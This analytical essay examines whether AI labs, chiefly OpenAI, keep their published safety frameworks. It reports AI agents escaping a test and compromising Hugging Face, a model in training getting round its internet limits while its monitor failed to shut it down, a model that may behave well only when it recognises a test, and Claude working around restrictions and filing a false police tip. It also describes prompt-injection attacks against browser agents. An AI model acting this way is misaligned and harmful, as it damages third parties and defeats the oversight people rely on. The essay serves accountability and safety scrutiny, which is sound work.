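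The states themselves also linked everyday harm to catastrophe. The Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that their grievances include AI agents that broke into other companies' systems and lied to users. The states allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing while the company undermined safety in pursuit of profit. Idaho listed the harms to the public as "lost loved ones, disturbing cyberattacks, and now a plausible threat of civilizational collapse".

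OpenAI answered that it had built protections for children and would keep improving them. In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, with stronger safeguards around subjects such as suicide. The Associated Press noted that all the incidents in the lawsuits might predate that version. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, said in October that some of the new protections didn't work as intended. On rogue agents, OpenAI said its review had found nothing comparable to the Hugging Face incident in July.

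These are allegations, and all but one of the attorneys general are Republicans, so the lawsuits are a poor guide to national opinion. But the claim about testing could matter more than the deepfakes. If a court found that OpenAI had misdescribed how it tested ChatGPT for everyday harms, readers would have good reason to doubt what its system cards say about tests for catastrophic ones.

### The same leaders

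OpenAI's executives are responsible for ChatGPT's growth, and they can also overrule the internal group that advises on catastrophic risk. In May 2025 The Atlantic published an article based on interviews with more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees. The extract in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* describes Altman as "seemingly trying to circumvent safety processes for expediency" shortly before the board fired him in 2023. The board had already discovered that he had not been forthcoming about several matters, including a breach of the rules of the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed releases.

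The same leaders can oversee consumer products and catastrophic risks through different procedures, though. Harms to a video app's users and dangers from weapons call for different experts, and catastrophic risks go through the framework's own review process. An executive might approve a video feature with little scrutiny and still hesitate to overrule a written warning about biological weapons.

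OpenAI has since reduced that separation by moving work on biological and cyber risks into the teams that build the systems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. The article also gives sensible reasons for the move. Warnings from a central risk team can get filed and forgotten, and analysts do better work close to the engineers. But the move also brings the people assessing the danger closer to the people trying to meet a launch date.

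### The same deadlines

Insiders' testimony about deadlines is the best evidence for the argument, because much of it describes product launches squeezing the catastrophic-risk tests themselves.

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. He resigned in May 2024, the week OpenAI launched GPT-4o, and wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He added that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power for its research, although OpenAI had promised it a fifth of what the company had secured by July 2023. Altman replied that Leike was right and OpenAI had a lot more to do. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), a former researcher said that by August 2024 nearly half of the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most work as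 well as people, had left.

Leike's complaint was about priorities in general, but in July 2024 The Washington Post reported a, specific case, which The Verge also covered in *OpenAI is plagued by safety concerns*. Employees said that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's tests for catastrophic harm into about a week to meet the launch date, and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. It later rated GPT-4o as low-risk for both biological weapons and cyberattacks, so the rush seems to have done no harm that time. Still, a consumer product's launch date had limited the time for testing whether the model could help cause a catastrophe.

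The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, down from months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks and that automation had made testing more efficient.

David Robinson's testimony from October 2026 carries unusual weight because he helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026) quotes the essay he published in The Atlantic after resigning, in which he wrote that the company fails to take the care he believes is needed as it "sprints from one launch to the next." He argued that iterative deployment guarantees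 periodic failure, and that the failures grow as the models do. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants and airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning. According to the Chinese technology outlet ifanr (2026), he had never met a colleague with a background in aviation or nuclear safety in his three and a half years at OpenAI.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reported that Robinson called his former OpenAI colleagues smart and hard-working people who "try to make good choices". If he is right, a company of well-meaning people can still break its safety promises because the schedule leaves too little time to keep them. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need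 to slow down".

People who resign in protest don't represent employees as a whole, and satisfied employees rarely write essays. Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor, within weeks of resigning. On the forum Hacker News, ifanr reported, many readers of Robinson's essay suspected that he had developed moral objections only after making his money, while others replied that only people with savings can risk speaking out.

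Emails that employees wrote before anything had gone wrong are harder to dismiss in this way. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (The New York Times, 2026) describes messages in which two employees told top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The attack on Hugging Face followed months later. Nobody has shown that better monitoring would have prevented it, but the employees had identified the weakness in advance.

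Shorter tests are not always worse, because a company with good automated tools may learn more in a week than it once did in three months, and it can start testing before it finishes a model. Outsiders can't tell how much of the lost time OpenAI has made up in these ways. The reported cases of shortened testing involve general-purpose models like the ones behind ChatGPT, which are both consumer products and potential sources of catastrophic risk. Sora 2 was a video model, so rushing its release would not necessarily have cut into testing for weapons risks. An observer can therefore learn more about catastrophic risk from a hasty ChatGPT update than from a hasty video app.

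### The same competitors

Competition on consumer products is easy to document. *OpenAI says it's worried about 'doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and … sloptimized feeds'* (O'Brien, 2025) noted that Meta had launched its own feed of AI videos a week before Sora. In December 2025 OpenAI declared a "code red" over Google's gains. Google's Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million, according to Fortune (2025), while visits to ChatGPT fell in November. A company can win back users by releasing a better model, which may also have more dangerous abilities.

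OpenAI's safety framework also allows for competition. Its escape clause applies when a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protections. Researchers told Huo (2026), in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, that the leading companies were concentrating on the race to build more capable systems while safety fell behind.

But a rushed launch is weak evidence against OpenAI in particular, because competition puts all AI companies under pressure. A deepfake scandal should count against one company more than its rivals only if those rivals faced the same temptation and resisted it. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

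The pressure may also affect different risks differently. A company that delays a video app loses users to a rival, and if it releases the app too early, it can usually apologise and repair the damage. But a mass-casualty attack using its model could destroy the company. Even a company that cared only about money would have reason to be stricter about weapons, unless its managers ignored such an attack as too unlikely.

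### Lax about videos and strict about weapons

A defender of OpenAI can accept every criticism of Sora and still reject the critics' conclusion. A company has limited experts and time, and should spend them where mistakes are worst and hardest to undo. On this view, being careless with a video app while guarding a biology programme reflects sensible priorities.

OpenAI's record offers some support for this. In July 2025, less than three months after the flattery episode, it released ChatGPT agent, which browses and carries out tasks for users. It applied the safeguards its framework requires for High biological risk, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. This time it acted on a doubt, whereas in April it had let good metrics outweigh its testers' doubts. In 2026 it again acted on a doubt, this time about GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities. OpenAI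 gave up fairly little in July, since it still launched the product. With Astra it also paused internal work, which was a bigger sacrifice, but only after the Hugging Face incident had embarrassed it in public.

Industrial history gives some reason to expect that a company's everyday safety record can differ from its handling of catastrophic risks. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. A review panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had taken its improving record on personal injuries as a sign that it was managing the risk of major accidents well. The injury record was misleading because preventing explosions takes different work from preventing falls.

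BP's example only partly supports OpenAI's defenders. BP did well on frequent, easily counted harms and badly on the rare one. If AI companies behave the same way, they will put most of their effort into whatever brings complaints, and their protection against catastrophe will be worse than their products suggest. A scandal over a consumer product would then be a bad sign, because the company would have failed even where users notice within hours. The disagreement therefore depends on whether a lab gives most care to the worst harms or to the most visible ones. Branch's complaint that OpenAI responds to the outrage of a few famous people suggests a focus on visible harms, while the precautions around ChatGPT agent suggest a focus on the worst ones.

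### Evidence that would tell the two apart

The most useful evidence would be a dated record of each launch showing when executives chose the release date, when each test began and ended, and what happened if a test ran late. A company that takes the most care over the worst harms would cut time from its checks on tone or copyright before cutting any from weapons tests, and would sometimes delay the release. The reports on GPT-4o in 2024 and on the monitoring of OpenAI's newest models in 2026 suggest the opposite, but they cover two episodes out of many, and reporters are more likely to hear about tests that executives rushed than about tests they protected.

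OpenAI's response to doubtful test results would also be informative. If it regularly delays or restricts models because an expert is uneasy about biological weapons, its decision to ignore unease about flattery is weak evidence about its safety framework. If it overrides both kinds of unease, critics have evidence for the link they draw between careless products and catastrophic risk. It would also help to know whether the staff and computing power for catastrophic-risk tests shrink when a product falls behind its rivals.

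Comparing companies is less promising. There are too few frontier labs to show reliably whether those with the worst product scandals also take the least care over weapons, and the most popular product attracts the most scrutiny. ChatGPT would produce more scandals than a little-used chatbot even if both companies took equal care.

Since July 2026, observers have had less need to infer from deepfakes how OpenAI handles dangerous systems. The attack on Hugging Face was a failure to control an AI agent, which is a catastrophic risk, and experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might already have crossed its own red lines. After OpenAI tightened its security, a model in training got round its limits on internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff but did not shut the model down automatically, though OpenAI had designed it to, according to ifanr's summary of Robinson's essay. These incidents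 are much better evidence than SpongeBob videos. The public has no comparable incident to learn from on biological weapons. The outside assessors whom OpenAI admitted in November 2026 could help by publishing the dates of its tests, which would not reveal how to make a weapon.

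## Model and agent launches measured against the companies' own rules

A deepfake app is only indirect evidence of how OpenAI would treat a dangerous model. Other launches provide more direct evidence, because the companies had already published rules about what they would do, which anyone could compare with the release. Critics have made such comparisons repeatedly since 2025, and several of their accusations hold up. Those that don't usually fail because the rule let the company decide whether it applied.

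### Reports that came late or not at all

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and called it its most intelligent model. Google had promised in the 2023 White House pledge to publish a report, including safety tests, for each significant new release more powerful than the existing frontier. It did not publish a model card until April 16, and the card included little about tests for dangerous abilities. Google explained that the release was "experimental" and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google in an open letter of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google answered that it was keeping them and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks.

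Google's explanation is weak because the White House pledge covered public releases, with no exception for experimental ones, and subscribers could use the model from the first day. The parliamentarians' accusation is harder to prove because the Seoul commitments include openness about how companies carry them out but set no deadline for a report on a particular model. Nobody has shown that Google skipped its tests, but for three weeks outsiders could not tell whether it had.

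OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card. Its reason was that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). OpenAI had promised to publish its findings with each *frontier* release, and it did publish a card for o3, a stronger model released the same week. So OpenAI probably kept its promise as worded, although publishing no report looks worse than publishing one late.

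Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Goldman and Kahn that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish safety tests of powerful new models. OpenAI's framework does little to address this complaint. It gives o1 and o3 as examples of frontier models but doesn't define the term, and the company's own Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases about which models the framework covers.

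### A rule that depends on competitors

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in the same week. Goldman and Kahn reported that the company had previously said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. The new version allowed it to release a model rated "High" if it had adequate safeguards. The old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so the change was smaller than it sounds.

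The escape clause for dangerous releases by rivals drew the most anger. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, took it as a sign that "none of what they say about AI safety is carved in stone". Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on extreme risks, said that the race to the bottom was speeding up. Other experts praised the rewrite for its clearer risk categories. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that it no longer required tests of fine-tuned models (versions given extra training for a particular purpose), but was glad overall to see the update.

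Marcus was right that the promise now depended partly on other companies. The conditions on the clause limit the damage, but the requirement that overall risk not meaningfully rise is weaker than it looks. Once a rival has released a dangerous model, a second one adds less to the total risk, so the test becomes easier to pass when the risk is already high. If every lab had such a clause, one reckless company could cause the others to lower their safety standards to slightly above its own.

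However, a promise with written exceptions may be more believable than an absolute one that nobody expects a company to keep. Observers at least know what to watch for. OpenAI did not rely on the clause when it explained its release of GPT-6 Astra in 2026.

OpenAI's standard for High models is that safeguards should "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, pointed out that this standard has no real content, because it would be right at any level of danger. This weakness is less noticed than the special clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards, but it matters more, because a company that decides for itself when a risk is sufficiently small has little need for such a clause.

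### GPT-5.3-Codex and the wording of a table

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI had not put in place the protections its own safety framework requires at that level against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. If so, OpenAI also broke SB 53, the California law that requires large AI developers to follow their own frameworks.

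*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's argument that the extra protections are needed only when high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intention in the model's system card. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

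The disputed passage is a row in a table. The words about autonomy are in the column describing the risk, in a sentence about models that could get round OpenAI's own monitoring. The next column lists what OpenAI must do, which includes having High-standard safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its makers' intentions) for "large-scale internal deployment". This column contains no condition about autonomy. Elsewhere the framework calls for a report on misalignment safeguards for any model rated High, and it lists a lack of autonomous ability among the arguments the report can include. OpenAI was therefore entitled to argue in that report that the model could not act alone, but not to skip the requirement for that reason.

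The evidence for the claim was also thin. OpenAI said it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitute measures and its experts' judgement. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

The Midas Project has the better case on the wording of the rule. It is less clear that the release itself broke the rule, which concerns large-scale use inside OpenAI that outsiders can't see. California's attorney general would not say whether the state was investigating.

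OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by amending the sentence before the launch. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the apparent violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets companies write and change their own rules. OpenAI instead clarified the rule in the same document that announced the model, which made it look as though the company had fitted the rule to the product. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and compromised Hugging Face. The disputed safeguards are meant to prevent that kind of failure, though the incident doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous.

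### Agents that web pages can mislead

AI agents have a weakness that ordinary programs don't, which security researchers call prompt injection. A language model receives its maker's instructions, the user's request and whatever it reads during the task as text. Developers label these parts and train the model to give a stranger's words less authority than the user's, but this training can fail. Anyone who can put text on a web page or in an email can therefore try to give the agent orders. For example, if a user asks an agent to sort their inbox, one of the emails might contain an instruction to delete all the others. A chatbot that follows such an instruction usually gives the user a bad answer, but an agent with access to the user's accounts can send messages, spend money or destroy files.

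Anthropic launched its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, in August 2025 as a pilot for 1,000 subscribers, and published the agent's failure rates in the announcement. It had tested the agent against 123 attacks based on 29 scenarios. Without special defences, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded, including one in which Claude followed instructions in a malicious message and deleted a user's emails. With the new defences, 11.2% still succeeded. Anthropic kept the pilot small while it worked on the problem, and blocked the agent from some types of sites, including financial services.

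OpenAI had opened ChatGPT agent to paying subscribers a month earlier, and Altman had warned against using it for high-stakes tasks. In October 2025 the company launched Atlas, a browser with ChatGPT built in, for Mac users worldwide, and let paying customers use an agent inside it. The next day its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote that prompt injection "remains a frontier, unsolved security problem". In its announcement, OpenAI mentioned thousands of hours of adversarial testing but gave no attack rate for the new browser.

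Neither company broke a rule on catastrophic risk, because a stolen password or an emptied inbox falls far below the thresholds in their frameworks. ChatGPT agent did trigger safeguards under OpenAI's framework, but these were for biological weapons. Anthropic had similarly tightened its weapons protections for Claude Opus 4 that May, because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. The ChatGPT agent launch therefore included visible precautions against a rare catastrophe, while OpenAI warned buyers about the weakness most likely to harm them.

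Anthropic's launch was more careful than OpenAI's. Anthropic measured the weakness and limited how many people were exposed to it while the failure rate was high. OpenAI admitted the weakness but released the product widely anyway. However, Anthropic had far fewer consumers to disappoint, so it had less to lose by limiting the release. Someone who saw only the numbers could easily have concluded that Anthropic was the less careful company, because it had a published failure rate of 11.2%.

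Defences have improved a great deal since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of injection attacks hidden in outside content, up from 96.23% for the model before it. The difference matters because agents may meet many attacks. If each attempt were independent, the chance that an agent falls for at least one of 100 would be

1 − 0.9623¹⁰⁰ ≈ 98% for the older model, and

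1 − 0.9979¹⁰⁰ ≈ 19% for Astra.

After 1,000 attempts, Astra's figure would be about 88%. These figures don't predict what users will experience, because real attackers' attempts aren't independent of each other and OpenAI adds other protections. The test may also make Astra look safer than it is, since OpenAI used the same kind of automated attacker in training and testing.

The card also covers tests with an outside company, Gray Swan. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, interpreted the comparison as showing that Claude Fable 5.1 was roughly ten times better than Astra at resisting these attacks. Mowshowitz wanted the two companies to collaborate on more such measures, which let outsiders compare products directly.

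### Releasing a model rated Critical

A much larger promise was at stake with Astra. OpenAI had committed to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. When it announced on August 7, 2026, that Astra might be such a model, it paused only the work that fell short of its new controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as slowing development "as required by the company's preparedness framework".

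Slowing down falls short of halting, but OpenAI has a reasonable defence. It listed stricter controls in the same announcement, including isolated test environments and encryption of the model's weights, so it could say that it had set a standard and was stopping only the work that failed to meet it. But OpenAI writes that standard itself, so a halt can last anywhere from no time to months.

OpenAI lost training time after the Hugging Face attack. It paused training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until August 28. It also began monitoring every use of Astra with tools, which it estimated added about 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner counted this kind of recurring expense as a costly signal. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that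 OpenAI had not monitored the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do.

OpenAI did fall short of one statement in its framework, though the statement was not quite a promise. In April 2025, it wrote that it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached the Critical level. On August 18, 2026, it said that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". About two weeks later, it classified and released Astra, its most dangerous model up to then, under the framework it had just called insufficient. A hurried rewrite of the framework might have been worse.

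OpenAI justified the release by arguing that criminals would struggle to misuse Astra and that Astra would not attack anyone on its own. To limit misuse, it relied on refusals and monitoring, and withheld the most dangerous functions. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that ordinary users could get help with defensive work such as reviewing code for flaws, but not with writing attacks. In November OpenAI introduced GPT‑6 Cyber, a specialised version for security professionals.

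To support the second claim, OpenAI reported that Astra set off about half as many serious alarms as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It also cited Astra's perfect score in the simulations modelled on the Hugging Face attack.

Mowshowitz accepted the Critical rating and agreed that Astra was safer than Sol for everyday work, but found the perfect score alarming. A fall of 50% to 75% in bad behaviour would have reassured Mowshowitz more than a fall to zero. A model that behaves well only because it recognises a test would get the same score as one that behaves well everywhere. There was some reason to suspect this, because on tasks that hadn't originally been tests, Astra's output mentioned a suspicion that it was being evaluated 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol.

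Isaac King, another commentator, objected that critics would have found any result worrying. Mowshowitz replied that a moderate improvement would have counted as good news, but this would be more convincing if he had said it before the results. Still, a score of zero on a test that the model may recognise is weak evidence of how it behaves when it thinks nobody is watching. OpenAI moved some way towards this view on September 9, six days after the launch, when it added to the system card that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", so people who read the card only on launch day saw a more confident version.

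Mowshowitz also doubted that the pauses meant much. OpenAI said it had been training a new internal model since August 28, the day it restarted the large run, and by September 1 it was running about 10,000 agents on that model to work on a mathematical problem. If a few days of training can produce a stronger model than Astra, a two-week delay adds little safety. And OpenAI could hardly have established in those few days that the new model was safe to use on such a scale.

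Outside evidence has mostly supported the Critical rating. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 cyber challenges, compared with 34 for Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, so OpenAI had some grounds for arguing against the stricter classification but chose it anyway. On December 1 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute still concluded that the results supported the Critical rating for both models.

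GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November. OpenAI had shelved the version in between, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope, according to *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026). By then a Critical rating no longer meant a long interruption, because OpenAI could reuse the safeguards it had built for the first model rated Critical, as the framework allows.

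### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project made a simpler accusation in September 2026. OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework that May to comply with SB 53. In it, the company said it would give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

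OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law and that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. But the framework has no separate rating for loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face attack had made widely known.

This accusation is stronger than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex because it doesn't depend on an ambiguous phrase, and anyone can look for the tiers in the system cards. OpenAI may have assigned them privately, and the Astra card's long section on alignment covers much of the same ground, so the company may have failed more at paperwork than at testing. But SB 53 is largely about paperwork, and it requires companies to publish summaries of the risk assessments they make under their frameworks. OpenAI did not explain in its reply where the tiers were.

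Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had asked California to strengthen the same law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A company can sincerely want a stricter law while failing to comply with the current one, but anyone deciding whether to believe OpenAI's commitments would reasonably give more weight to the missing tiers than to the request.

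### Claude on real websites

A month later, Anthropic reported a failure of its own in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including sites run by American government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked the tip as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

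Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal, and none of the published cases came close to the harms its framework covers. It deserves credit for disclosing them, though less because of the delay. The incidents also make the comparison between its small browser pilot and OpenAI's wide releases less flattering to Anthropic. In August 2025 it limited customers' access to an agent it didn't fully trust, but a year later it was still running models on the live internet in its own tests without enough supervision to notice a false police tip for two months.

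OpenAI's failure was similar. After the Hugging Face attack, it said the safeguards on its public products at the time would probably have prevented the attack, but the test in which it happened did not use them. Someone who judged either company only by its launches would have seen the better-guarded part of its work. After the disclosure, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

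## What forums and the press say when a product launches

Few people compare a new model with its maker's published rules. If launches change how everyone else regards safety promises, what people post online at the time should show some sign of it. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) examines a large collection of Reddit posts to find out how far people trust generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images) and why. The study did not ask about safety promises, so its results bear only indirectly on whether launches change how people regard them.

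### Trust and distrust on Reddit

The researchers looked through about 90 of Reddit's discussion groups, or subreddits, and chose 39 that dealt with AI and related technology. The posts run from ChatGPT's launch on November 30, 2022, to June 30, 2025. The researchers narrowed 1.9 million posts to 230,576 by keeping those that mentioned generative AI or a particular model and dropping deleted and very short ones.

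The researchers paid people recruited online to label a sample of 2,690 posts as expressing trust, distrust, both or neither. A post from a student pleased with a physics cheat sheet from ChatGPT counted as trust, and a complaint that GPT-4 no longer followed instructions counted as distrust. Five people read each post, and the researchers kept the 2,227 posts on which at least three agreed. They then tested language models against these human labels and had the best one, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, label the whole collection.

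GPT-5.1 classified 31% of the posts as expressing trust, 26% as distrust, 1% as both and 41% as neither. In most months, roughly 30 to 35% of posts expressed trust and 20 to 30% expressed distrust, with trust slightly more common throughout.

The study also recorded the grounds for each attitude, and a post could have several. Pessianzadeh and colleagues published these counts for the full collection:

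| Grounds for trust | Posts | Grounds for distrust | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 70,851 | Unreliability | 56,257 |
| Familiarity | 57,496 | Incompetence | 42,312 |
| Reliability | 48,011 | Unfamiliarity | 24,469 |
| Transparency | 35,514 | Opaqueness | 24,407 |
| Benevolence | 21,887 | Deception | 23,478 |
| Integrity | 8,480 | Dishonesty | 17,631 |
| | | Malevolence | 10,303 |

Nearly every trusting Reddit post praised what the AI could do, while only about 11% mentioned integrity, meaning that the AI follows ethical principles its users accept. About 28% of distrustful posts mentioned the opposite, which the study calls dishonesty. So Reddit users seem to bring up principles more often when they are complaining.

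In every category, most Reddit users based their view on their own use of AI. Among the less common reasons, general impressions of AI appeared more often in trusting posts, and mentions of the companies responsible appeared more often in distrustful ones. The link between distrust and mentions of companies gives the argument about launches some support, although most users were judging whether the chatbot did what they asked.

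### Peaks around releases

The number of posts jumped when ChatGPT came out, and again around GPT-4 in March 2023, Meta's Llama 2 that July and OpenAI's developer day in November. It peaked in April and May 2025, around the releases of Llama 4 and Claude 4. Trust also rose in mid-2023, after GPT-4 and Llama 2, and distrust spiked around the developer day.

The rise in trust counts against the view that launches generally make people suspicious. The rise in distrust could support that view, but it came in November 2023, when OpenAI held its developer day on the 6th and its board fired Sam Altman on the 17th. The study groups posts by month, so it can't separate reactions to the new products from reactions to the firing.

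Even without such a coincidence, a peak near a release doesn't show that the release caused it, because AI companies release models so often that almost any peak will fall close to one. A better test would compare posts from the days just before and after each launch with posts from ordinary weeks, counting only posts that discuss a company's conduct. The Reddit data includes the dates needed for this comparison.

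### How reliable the labels are

The human labellers often disagreed. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, which indicates moderate agreement (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). For 39% of the posts the researchers kept, only three of the five labellers agreed on the label.

The lead of trust over distrust is also less certain than it looks from the steady monthly figures. In the human-labelled sample, distrustful posts outnumbered trusting ones by 979 to 812. GPT-5.1 labelled the full collection and found more trusting posts than distrustful ones. It also labelled 41% of posts as neither, compared with 17% in the sample. Either the sample differed from the rest of the posts, or the model labelled posts differently from the human labellers.

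The labels are least reliable for integrity, the ground that matters most for judging promises. The researchers scored their classifiers on F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier misses posts or flags the wrong ones. For the main results, they counted a post as mentioning a ground if at least one reader had marked it. The best score was 0.97 for competence and 0.26 for integrity. A classifier with a score of 0.26 might find only a quarter of the posts it should and be wrong about three-quarters of those it flags.

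The count of 8,480 posts about integrity is therefore close to a guess. But the human-labelled sample also supports the finding that integrity rarely comes up. A majority of readers saw integrity in only 58 posts, compared with 747 for competence. At least one reader saw it in 580, so people may touch on the subject fairly often without making it plain.

Reddit users are younger and more interested in technology than the general population, and the study covers only posts in English. It is also a flawed measure of belief in safety promises, because it would count a happy post about a cheat sheet as trust even if the writer was convinced that OpenAI would break its word about a dangerous model.

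### The quarrel over Claude 3

Anthropic's release of Claude 3 in March 2024 started a dispute on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who study or worry about AI risk, about whether the company had broken a promise. The release is not among the launches that Pessianzadeh and colleagues link to a peak on Reddit.

Anthropic announced that Opus, the largest Claude 3 model, outperformed its peers on most common tests and was "leading the frontier of general intelligence". This surprised readers who believed Anthropic had committed not to push the frontier by releasing models better than its competitors' models. They feared that such a release would make other companies hurry.

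The belief that Anthropic would not push the frontier with its launches had several sources. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, understood from Dario Amodei that the company was committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". An Effective Altruism Forum post on *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* repeats this account but adds that it was never a firm public commitment. Gwern said a long conversation with Amodei in October 2022 had left much the same impression: Anthropic would build the best models it could for safety research, but offer the public only second-best ones and wait for someone else to go first.

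In March 2023, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* reported hearing from an Anthropic employee that the company wanted to be near the front of the AI race but not at the very front, to avoid speeding it up. The commenter already doubted that releasing the first Claude fitted this plan.

Anthropic's published statements were vaguer. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company wrote that "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities", but it was explaining why it seldom published research on making models more capable. It added that it had released the first Claude only after the gap with other public models had narrowed. In a podcast interview, Amodei said that Anthropic shouldn't be "racing ahead" and should work with models reasonably close to the best available. None of these statements rules out releasing the best model on the market,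 though a reader could easily think otherwise.

Critics also pointed to a leaked investor presentation in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Investors seemed unlikely to fund the company on that basis if it did not intend to lead. Gwern thought the two messages could be reconciled, since a company might hold a large lead in private and release only what it needed to.

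### Whether Claude 3 pushed the frontier

People disagreed about whether Anthropic had broken the supposed promise. Most of the test results in its announcement compared Opus with the original GPT-4, which was a year old. A newer version of GPT-4 scored higher than Opus on the tests for which figures existed, as Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote. One commenter first concluded from these figures that Claude 3 did not substantially advance the frontier, but after using it for a day decided that it advanced the frontier at least a little, mainly in coding and mathematics.

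A promise not to "meaningfully" advance the frontier leaves room to argue about whether a small lead breaks it. Some critics thought the announcement mattered more than the test results. They argued that Anthropic could not tell customers it was leading the frontier while telling the people who had relied on its restraint that it wasn't. A defender of the company chose to disregard the marketing because companies routinely exaggerate. But if outsiders disregard what a company says publicly about its own products, they have very little else they can use to hold it to a promise.

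### The defence

In April 2024, the LessWrong post *Anthropic AI made the right call* defended the release on economic grounds. If OpenAI alone had the best model, it could charge high prices and attract enormous investment. When several companies sell comparable products, investors can't tell which company will win, so they divide their money and expect lower profits. On this view, a strong competitor to GPT-4 might slow OpenAI down.

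The first person to reply objected that this missed the main complaint, which was about honesty. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, later recalled hearing of the supposed commitment only once before Claude 3 came out, as hearsay. He had talked regularly with Anthropic's senior staff before joining the company, and had understood their remarks about careful releases as thoughts on strategy. A critic replied that another Anthropic employee had described the idea as widespread in 2022. Hubinger disputed that account of what the employee had said.

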